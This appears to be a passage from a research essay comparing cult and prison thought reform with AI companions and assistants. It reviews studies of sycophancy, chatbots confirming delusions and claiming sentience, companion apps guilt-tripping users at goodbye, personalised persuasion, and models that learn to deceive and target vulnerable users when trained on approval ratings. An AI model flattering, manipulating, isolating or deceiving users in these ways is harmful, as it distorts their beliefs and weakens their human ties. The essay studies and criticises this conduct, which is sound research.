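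Coercive groups could also exaggerate what they knew about a member. Soviet interrogators nearly always acted as though they already knew all of a prisoner's crimes, and a frightened prisoner might believe them. When Vincent reached Hong Kong, he thought that someone was spying on him and that somebody else might be telling Lifton what to ask. He also told different people different things. Over dinner he confessed his crimes to a wealthy merchant who reminded him of a judge, and the next morning he wrote to his wife and denied them all. "When I feel safe I am on one side," he explained. Anyone who interviewed him only once, at that dinner or the next day, would have formed a confident but misleading account.

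Over time, former members can settle on one account of their experience, but they may take that account from someone else. Hassan writes in *Robert Jay Lifton’s Eight Criteria of Thought Reform (Brainwashing, Mind Control)* that Lifton's 1961 book was instrumental in his deprogramming from the Unification Church in 1976. His memories of the church may still be accurate, but if he describes it in Lifton's terms, his description is weaker evidence for Lifton's theory than one from a former member who had never heard of the theory.

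Hu is more useful than most witnesses because he also wrote reports for the cadres, who mainly asked him how students were behaving and progressing. But he was one group leader at one university, he disliked the work, and he didn't attend the meetings where officials discussed his own case. Wolff and Hinkle could describe Soviet planning in detail, but they couldn't say how often the plans were right.

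The second premise is probably true of Chinese thought reform and of the Unification Church's workshops. The people in charge of both had plenty of feedback, and the Chinese also had extensive records, but there is little sign that either accurately predicted what individuals would do or relied on such predictions. This conclusion deserves low confidence because the evidence comes largely from former prisoners and members, who could not see what the controllers expected. Records from the controllers would help most, especially any noting what they expected a prisoner or recruit to do before he did it.

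## How much of a person's environment an AI companion or assistant controls

A company that runs a chatbot controls the chatbot's replies, but not where the user sleeps, who lives with her or what else she reads. Chinese prison officials controlled all of those things, and the Unification Church controlled most of them for a weekend.

An AI companion is a chatbot that people design or use for an ongoing personal relationship. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer companions with invented personalities, and many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had turned to AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% of all respondents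 did so weekly and 4% daily. Far more had used a general assistant for this than a companion app.

### What the company controls and what it doesn't

| Lever | What the company controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the replies assert, confirm or leave out | Other websites, newspapers, relatives, rival chatbots |
| Contact | Whether the replies encourage the user to see other people | Whether she sees them |
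| Time | Round-the-clock availability, reminders, the reply to a goodbye | Her work, meals and sleep |
| Language | The words the replies use for her experiences | How everyone else talks |
| Approval | Praise and agreement, in any amount | What other people think of her |
| Cost of leaving | The companion's memory, personality and price | Her home, her job and the door |

An AI companion or assistant controls very little of a user's environment compared with a prison or a camp. Nobody stops users from calling their families. A chatbot is also only one voice, whereas Dr Vincent heard the same accusations from everyone in his cell. The students in Asch's conformity experiments almost never gave in when only one person contradicted them.

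Other differences favour the company. The Unification Church needed many reliable members to accompany every guest, and they could not be available day and night. The company can provide a chatbot to every user at once, at any hour. Kirk and colleagues put the combined users of the popular companion services in the hundreds of millions. A method that worked on one person in ten thousand would be useless to a small church, but among 100 million users it would work on 10,000.

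A chatbot can also become a user's main confidant. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) told a chatbot about problems they wouldn't take to friends and family, because people get tired of listening to complaints. The participant still has friends, and the company didn't have to keep them away, but they no longer hear about these problems and so can't offer a different view of them.

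### Agreement and praise

A chatbot company controls the approval its chatbot gives users more fully than any other means of influence. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when its replies agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, which can reward agreement.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments on conflicts between people. Participants who read sycophantic replies in a hypothetical chat were 28% less willing to repair the conflict than those who read non-sycophantic ones. In live chats, the difference was 10%. In both experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic version more and were more likely to say they would return to it. Flattery can therefore also affect a person's contact with others, since the other person in the conflict is less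 likely to get an apology. But the experiments measured only stated intentions, and some participants may have made up with the other person anyway.

The guests who joined the Unification Church in Galanter's study had weaker outside ties than those who dropped out late. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that AI flattery, by contrast, affected people with strong social networks about as much as people with weak ones. If both findings are right, close friends help keep a person from moving into a commune, but may not prevent AI flattery from making time with those friends feel more effortful.

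### Conversations that confirmed delusions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from none to severe for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to Claude, or leave it to make decisions that depended on her values.

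About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false beliefs, a category that covers replies that confirmed a delusion or supplied invented facts. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the first rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

Some of these users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were following them. Over dozens of exchanges, they offered ordinary events as proof and received replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users usually raised the suspicion themselves, then built on it after the chatbot agreed. In the terms used for the closed camp, the chatbot supplied feedback without any plan for what the user should end up believing.

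The risks were much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Some replies called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave or to "block them". These replies are the study's closest parallel to a controller cutting off outside contact, although some of the partners may have been abusive. The 8% also includes much milder cases, so it doesn't measure how often users were isolated. Some of the most dependent users dismissed therapy or family as useless, and some avoided other help even though Claude's replies had recommended it.

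There are reasons to treat these rates cautiously. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The study also counted conversations, so it doesn't show what share of people ever have a bad one. And a company was studying its own product, though it published some unwelcome results, including that users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

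*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had been harmed by chatbot use, according to them or their relatives. Most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%.

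Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in another 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases according to the paper's main analysis, but in 17% according to another passage.

Moore and colleagues chose participants because they had come to harm, and recruited many of them through a support group, so their rates don't measure how common such conversations are. Studies of deprogrammed cult members had the same weakness. The logs are better evidence than any former member's testimony in one respect, because they preserve every word on both sides, while Vincent had to remember what his cellmates shouted.

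The logs also contain something like Lifton's loaded language. Every participant had talked with the chatbot about awakening, consciousness or similar themes. One asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another, and the chatbot called the result a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". The user and the chatbot developed this vocabulary together, with no leader to set it and no group to repeat it. It is weaker than the jargon of a group that lives together, because anyone the user met in daily life would have found it strange.

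Companies can change how much of a user's environment their chatbots control. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models in late 2025. The messages came from an invented user who was isolated, short of sleep and sliding into psychosis. Three Claude 4.5 models advised him to step back from the chatbot on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. The two GPT-5.1 models came to describe his state in clinical terms but never advised him to step back. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, treated his delusions as an ordinary subject all month.

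A reply that sends the user away points him towards other people, and the company gives up its hold on his time. Such a reply can also come too soon. Sterna and colleagues thought Claude Haiku 4.5, which began sending the user away on day 3, treated mild oddities as illness. Each model was tested in only one conversation, and the script didn't change in response to replies, so the experiment can't show whether a real user would have taken the advice.

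### Loneliness, dependence and time

MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI ran the largest early trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

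By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain either result. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for emotional dependence.

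Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial doesn't show that the extra minutes caused any of this. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which addresses the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people talk to chatbots more. But that adjustment doesn't account for events during the trial. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for half an hour a night and finish the month lonelier, whether the chatbot made him feel worse, better or no different.

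A similar problem affects the comparison between voice and text. People with a voice version were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. But voice also made people talk for longer, with the two voice versions averaging 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore no longer compares the randomly assigned groups.

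Kirk and colleagues randomised how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship. They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that went with warm, personal, self-disclosing replies, then added or subtracted it at different strengths to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very friendly. A group of 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

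On scales from 0 to 100, people who used a friendly version of the AI were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used a cold one, and felt 10 points better understood. They also relied on it slightly more. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment. The friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Four weeks of use produced no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

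Participants were randomly assigned to versions, so the warmth caused the extra attachment. This is better evidence than the link between minutes and loneliness. The effects were modest, though, and people can be sad to lose something that didn't harm them. The friendliest versions were also more extreme than most products. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model a little over a quarter of the way from neutral to their friendliest version. Models were becoming friendlier by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

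In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 existing users of the companion app Character.AI and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues describe this as consistent with chatbots displacing human company. Because all three measurements came from the same survey, the results are equally consistent with people turning to chatbots after losing human company.

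How a chatbot affects loneliness also depends on what it replaces. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another trial, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research in which some users reported rehearsing for social situations with a companion. Someone who practises a difficult phone call with a chatbot and then makes the call has gained human contact.

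A scoping review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats it as documented that some groups of users come to depend on chatbots and replace other people with them, but says there is no estimate yet of how much of this chatbots cause across the population. That seems right. In month-long trials, using a chatbot for a few minutes a day has not made people noticeably isolated. But the heaviest users are the most likely to lose their other contacts, and researchers can't ethically assign people to talk to a chatbot for six hours a day.

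Researchers have also started testing whether assistants offer themselves as substitutes for other people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a model to check replies to lonely or dependent users and flag any that support withdrawing from relationships or imply that the assistant understands the user better than humans can. The check exempts conversations where the user asked the assistant to play a companion, best friend or confidant. This avoids penalising role-play but leaves out the people most likely to use a chatbot in place of a friend.

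### What happens when a user says goodbye

The user can always close the app, so a company that earns money from her attention has a reason to make her hesitate. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps replied to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat with a companion for four exchanges and then send a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand.

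Five of the six apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai) produced manipulative replies. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz and averaged 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues identified six tactics and tested five of them on 1,161 American adults. Each participant spent 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then had to send a goodbye. After Jessie replied, they could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

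| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
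| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Physical restraint | The chatbot "grabs" the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

Every participant in a group got the same sentence, whatever they had told Jessie in the previous 15 minutes. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, promising one more thing worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. A company can therefore lengthen the average conversation without modeling each user or building much of a relationship with them.

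Pressing people to stay lengthened the conversation by less than a minute and a half, though. Part of the difference may be courtesy, since the ordinary goodbye gave people nothing to answer. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which someone had replied, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. One participant reassured Jessie, the chatbot, that it had been "more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

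Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising something extra. Anger went with sending more messages but not with staying longer, which fits someone who stops to tell the chatbot off. Participants also rated their guilt, but it didn't explain why they stayed. One chat with a stranger may be too short to produce much guilt. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes a user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it wasn't real.

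Pressure can also drive people away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The needy reply and the one that described grabbing the user's arm raised this rating from 46 out of 100 to 70 or more. The reply that promised one more thing left it unchanged, even though it had kept people longest. A company that watched only its own figures would have reason to drop the first two replies and keep the third.

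The reply also has no effect on anyone who leaves without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% contained a goodbye, though more than half of the longest ones did. The tactics would mostly reach the users who were already talking the most.

### What a user loses by leaving for good

Someone who permanently leaves an AI companion gives up much less than someone who leaves a commune. She keeps her home, her savings and her job. About a quarter of the people Zhang and colleagues reached a second time had stopped using Character.AI, and some of the people they couldn't reach had probably stopped too. De Freitas and colleagues mention that the industry loses many users over the long run. Like new religious movements, companion apps lose many of the people they attract and keep some who are strongly attached.

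People with AI companions can lose the companion itself when the company changes the chatbot. For *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed about 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit community. Their participants found changes by the company more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many members of AI companion communities complained that their companions had changed. Some saved the instructions that defined their companion and used them with another company's chatbot.

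A user who can recreate her AI companion on another service can leave any one company more easily than a member could leave the Unification Church, because the member could not take the church with her. But a company can change every user's companion overnight by updating a model, and no cult leader could do that to every member's closest friend. People with AI companions may also have close human relationships. Five of the 13 people interviewed had human partners, and all but one of those partners knew about the AI.

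### Retention by design and effects nobody intended

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines isolation as distance from other people that arises within a relationship with a chatbot or is made worse by it. A user can become isolated in this sense without anyone intending it, and whether there is intent varies with the means of control.

Designers chose to fit replies to what users rate highly, but they surely didn't want a model to confirm a user's belief that the police are stalking her. OpenAI described GPT-4o's behaviour as "overly flattering or agreeable". The farewell replies are harder to judge. Five apps that make money from engagement produced them and the wellness app didn't, which suggests that commercial incentives matter, but doesn't show that anyone instructed the models to write them. Several of the apps offer huge numbers of characters, many written by users, and a model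 trained on romantic fiction may write like a clingy lover without being instructed to. Companies' instructions to their models and records of their tests would settle this. If a company discovers such replies by accident and keeps them because people stay longer, they have become part of the design.

The delusion studies show that a conversation can help to change what someone believes, but not that a company could choose the belief. Chinese officials wanted every prisoner to arrive at the same doctrine. In the chat logs, one user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and another tried to found a church, and no company wanted either result. Companies plausibly do want people to keep using the product, and the best-measured effect of that kind is that users stay for a minute or so after saying goodbye.

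### The lawsuits and the new rules

In November 2025, two American legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Moore and colleagues, the allegations include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The press had earlier covered the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 and used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who was 16 and used ChatGPT. Claims that chatbots caused or contributed to users' deaths are allegations. A complaint includes only the parts of the conversations that one side selected, and even with a complete log, a reader can't tell what a user would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI has since announced changes to how ChatGPT handles users in crisis, and Character.AI said it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18.

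California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and mainly concerns what users are told and how long they spend with a chatbot. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from agreeing with everything a user writes.

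China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. The draft published by the country's internet regulator in December 2025 dealt more directly with human contact and leaving. It told providers not to make replacing human contact a design goal, required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and barred providers from obstructing users who wanted to leave an emotional companion. That last rule would be easy to apply to a chatbot that "grabs" a user's arm, but harder to apply to one that says it has one more thing to tell them, the tactic that kept people the longest in the American experiment.

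## Does AI influence depend on a model of the individual?

The chatbot's reply to a goodbye that kept people talking longest was the same for every user. Changing someone's mind may take more knowledge of that person, and a chatbot company can collect a lot of it. How much this knowledge helps depends on how well it predicts that person's behavior and how much more persuasive the chatbot becomes by using the prediction.

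### How predictable people are

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how American 15-year-olds and their families were faring. Researchers had followed the families since the child's birth and had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families by the time the child was nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes, including school grades and eviction. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, scored them with

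R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of guessing the average)

Guessing the average for everybody would score 0, and a perfect prediction would score 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, including the mother's education, did almost as well.

Individuals remain hard to predict even with newer methods and much larger datasets. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had 147 researchers predict which Dutch residents would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The best model used survey answers and identified 66% of the people who did. It scored 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while a model that used only whether and when people intended to have children scored 0.64. Models that used records of the whole Dutch population,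 including a fine-tuned language model, did no better than the survey models.

Some of the shortfall is due to chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that it alone would limit the best possible survey model to a score between 0.86 and 0.94. The rest comes from imperfect data and methods, or from kinds of chance they didn't simulate. Asking a person about her plans may help more in forecasting what she will do than detailed records of her past.

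*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that are each given one real person's answers to over 500 questions and then answer new questions as that person. Across 164 new outcomes, the average correlation between twins and people was 0.20. The twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for a model given only each person's demographics and 73.4% for one given no information about the person.

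A model can score that well by predicting the average answer for everybody. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) subtracted the average answer to each question to measure how far each person differed from it. In four datasets, the language models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of those differences.

In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their differences from the average persisted, so they were not simply answering at random. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question. For example, a person might like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander. Someone's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific variation, while the language model recovered about 10%. People are therefore considerably more predictable than these models' results suggest.

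*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) got better results from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Given an interview and survey answers, the model correctly predicted 72.8% of a person's answers on a general social survey, compared with 60.4% from demographics alone. When asked again two weeks later, people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. But the extra information didn't improve predictions of what people did in games played for real money.

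The survey covered subjects such as politics, religion and family, which may explain part of the success. Ahn and colleagues also found that language models did much better on questions about support for policies than on other questions. A person's political views are usually correlated, so a model can use some of them to predict others.

None of these studies tested an individual model as defined here, meaning one that predicts how a particular person would respond to different treatments. A chatbot might have accurate information that a man opposes a new airport but be unable to predict whether statistics or a neighbour's story would change his mind.

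### Persuasion with and without personal data

Researchers can test more directly whether personal data helps persuasion by giving it to some persuaders and withholding it from others. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, put 900 people into ten-minute online debates, either with each other or with GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without it (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). The same information did not detectably help human debaters.

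The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it, but that result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in odds at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data out-argued ordinary people, but not that the data was the reason.

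*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain more precisely in a far larger set of experiments. Its 76,977 participants, all British adults, each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average condition moved them 9.4 points. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. One put the participant's explanation of their view into the model's instructions. The other two trained models on participants' views and demographics.

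| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimated from the trend) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

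Every use of personal data added less than one point of persuasion. Information was effective, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports similar results. Models given the same instruction to supply information moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary human persuaders, who moved them 4.7 points. A general strategy was enough to beat people who could read their partner's replies and respond as they saw fit.

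Knowing the individual may matter more outside political arguments, though. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied advice about relationships. They assigned 992 people to talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile drawn from a long survey. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and more useful, but by about the same amount in all three groups.

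At first, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you too soon may feel intrusive. But they acknowledge in a note that the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have been the cause. Over the five days, the number of personal details people revealed rose fastest with the memory version. The study was designed to detect moderate differences, so it could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

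### Why the findings differ

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research on personalised persuasion as conflicting, but the conflict is smaller than the headline figures suggest because they come from different comparisons. The 81% in Salvi's debates compares GPT-4 given personal data about its opponent with a human given none, while Hackenburg's 0.43 points compares a model with and without such data. When GPT-4 with the data is compared with GPT-4 without it, Salvi's experiment was too small to rule out either that personalisation slightly reduced the odds of persuasion or that it doubled them.

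In the debates, GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't present as many facts as Hackenburg's models did. Choosing the right argument for the listener may matter more when there is space for only one, though nobody has tested this. Studies also measure different outcomes. One 2024 experiment found clear gains from matching messages to psychological profiles, but it relied partly on people's ratings of how persuasive the messages were, which may differ from how much they changed their minds.

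In a conversation, even a chatbot with no personal data reads what the user writes and responds to it. Hackenburg's experiments therefore measured what background data adds to this feedback, which may already supply most of the useful information. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no advantage for tailored messages from GPT-4 over generic ones. The paper suggests that the best case for a policy might appeal to nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 might have misjudged what different groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with critics that the result doesn't rule out effective personalisation, since they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it.

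This ambiguity affects all of these experiments. The value of prediction, as defined earlier, assumes a controller who knows exactly how each person would respond. If the chatbots' models of their listeners were as poor as the digital twins, 0.43 points is what a poor individual model adds, and an accurate one might add much more. But if people respond to a good set of facts in much the same way, even an accurate model would add little.

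Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing the same people repeatedly. Each participant would have several conversations on different issues, some built on facts and others on stories. If those who responded best to stories the first time did so again, a chatbot could exploit that difference between people. Otherwise, it would have little to learn about them. Ahn and colleagues asked people for their opinions repeatedly, but none of these persuasion experiments repeatedly measured how the same people responded to persuasion.

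### Training on users' approval

A chatbot can become manipulative even if nobody gave it a target or a plan. During training, a model produces varied replies to similar messages. If developers train it on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up, highly rated kinds of reply become more common. This training reinforces a flattering lie as much as an honest answer if both get a thumbs-up.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

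Suppose that two of 100 users approve of manipulative replies 95% of the time, and the other 98 approve of them 20% of the time. All 100 approve of honest replies 70% of the time.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.5% |
| Manipulative only with the two susceptible users | 70.5% |

The third policy scores highest, so training will tend towards it if anything in the two users' messages identifies them. The company's ratings would rise by half a point. An employee who read 50 random conversations would find an average of one that was manipulative, and might dismiss it as a fluke.

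A model trained this way treats a new user differently because her messages resemble those of people who rewarded manipulation before. This amounts to a crude prediction about her, so the model does more than react, even if it has no plan. Soviet interrogators made similar predictions when they sorted prisoners into the timid and the proud.

The simulation can't show how common this is among real users, whose susceptibilities may be harder to recognise. But in the study of Claude conversations described earlier, users gave the riskier ones a thumbs-up more often than average, so real feedback contains the kind of signal that caused the problem in the simulation. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations with real people to pick whichever reply would change opinions most. Using this model made open-source chatbots more persuasive and, as a side effect, lowered the share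 of accurate claims by about two percentage points.

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models told of a target's weaknesses, such as anxiety or a dislike of conflict, tailored unethical tactics to them, even when the goal was harmless. But GPT-4o played the targets, so the experiment does not show that the tailoring works on people.

There is no direct evidence here that a commercial chatbot has learned to pick out susceptible users. A company could check by comparing how its model treats different kinds of users before and after training on ratings, since an average over all users would hide the change.

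### Remembering what worked

A chatbot that stores past conversations can seem to understand its users when it is only using feedback, such as by repeating a compliment that a user liked yesterday. Experiments on memory are therefore weak evidence about prediction. The memory version in Akbulut's study had summaries of what people had said and instructions for tailoring its advice, but no record of which advice each person had followed. It was also designed to help. Its failure to make people feel closer is little evidence about how a system that records which tactics work would perform. Akbulut and colleagues also report that in the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots described earlier, memory of past chats made users more likely to see the AI as a friend but didn't make the conversations more appealing.

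Hackenburg's reply-selecting model is a borderline case. At each turn it scored 12 or 20 possible replies by how much each was likely to change the participant's opinion, given the conversation so far, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. Each score was a forecast of how one person would respond to a reply they had not yet seen. But the forecasts were based on other people's conversations, and the selected replies also tended to contain more facts, which persuade people in general. Nobody knows how much of the gain in persuasion came from anything particular to the participant.

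One way to find out would be to swap what the system has learned from one user with what it has learned from another. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person's predicted opinions to a different participant, the variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. A persuasion experiment could similarly take the tactics that had worked on one person and try them on another. If they worked equally well, the system would have learned about people in general.

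### A far more capable system

The experiments so far lasted minutes or days, and the largest one used AI models from May 2025 or earlier. A much more capable assistant might talk to someone every day for a year. It could build a good model of that person by trial and error, so it would not need to start with one.

This is plausible for small, frequent choices. A standard statistical test needs about 390 tries of each reply to tell one that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time. At ten tries a day, that takes eleven weeks. A system that shifted towards whatever seemed to be working would benefit sooner, and it could start with what had worked on millions of other users. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that there is something to learn about each person, since most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's is stable.

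Such a system might also select the person's news, summarise her messages and draft her replies. It would then affect her information and her contact with other people, as well as giving her approval. In the invented camp described earlier, closing off the surroundings helped the recruiter more than knowing each guest's type. An assistant that could do both would have more influence than the chatbots in any of these experiments.

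But trial and error needs repetition, and the most important decisions are rare. A woman can respond to hundreds of compliments in a few months, but she leaves her husband or joins a religious movement perhaps once. The assistant would have to predict large decisions from small reactions, and such predictions have been poor. Over a year, she could also change or notice what the assistant is doing.

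The existing effects may not accumulate over time either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points on average. In a follow-up of one of their experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after a nine-minute conversation, and a daily assistant could keep renewing it. But this effect concerns a single political issue, and changing someone's view of a housing policy is much easier than changing whom she trusts or how she lives. In the debates, an informed GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over a human on the topics where opinions were strongest.

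AI can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour. The experiments counted people as having signed in support of a cause only if they completed every step. But signing takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to give up a friend or a job.

People can also leave, or ask somebody else. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. For some of them, the interface pointed out the chatbot's tactics and likely motives as they talked, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim. The researchers had built the chatbot and chosen its aim, which would make its motives easier to expose than a company's, but the result suggests that a second source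 of advice can undo much of the influence, as one honest ally did in Asch's experiments. An assistant that filtered the user's other sources would weaken this protection, so the strength of the objection depends on how much else the user reads and whom they still talk to.

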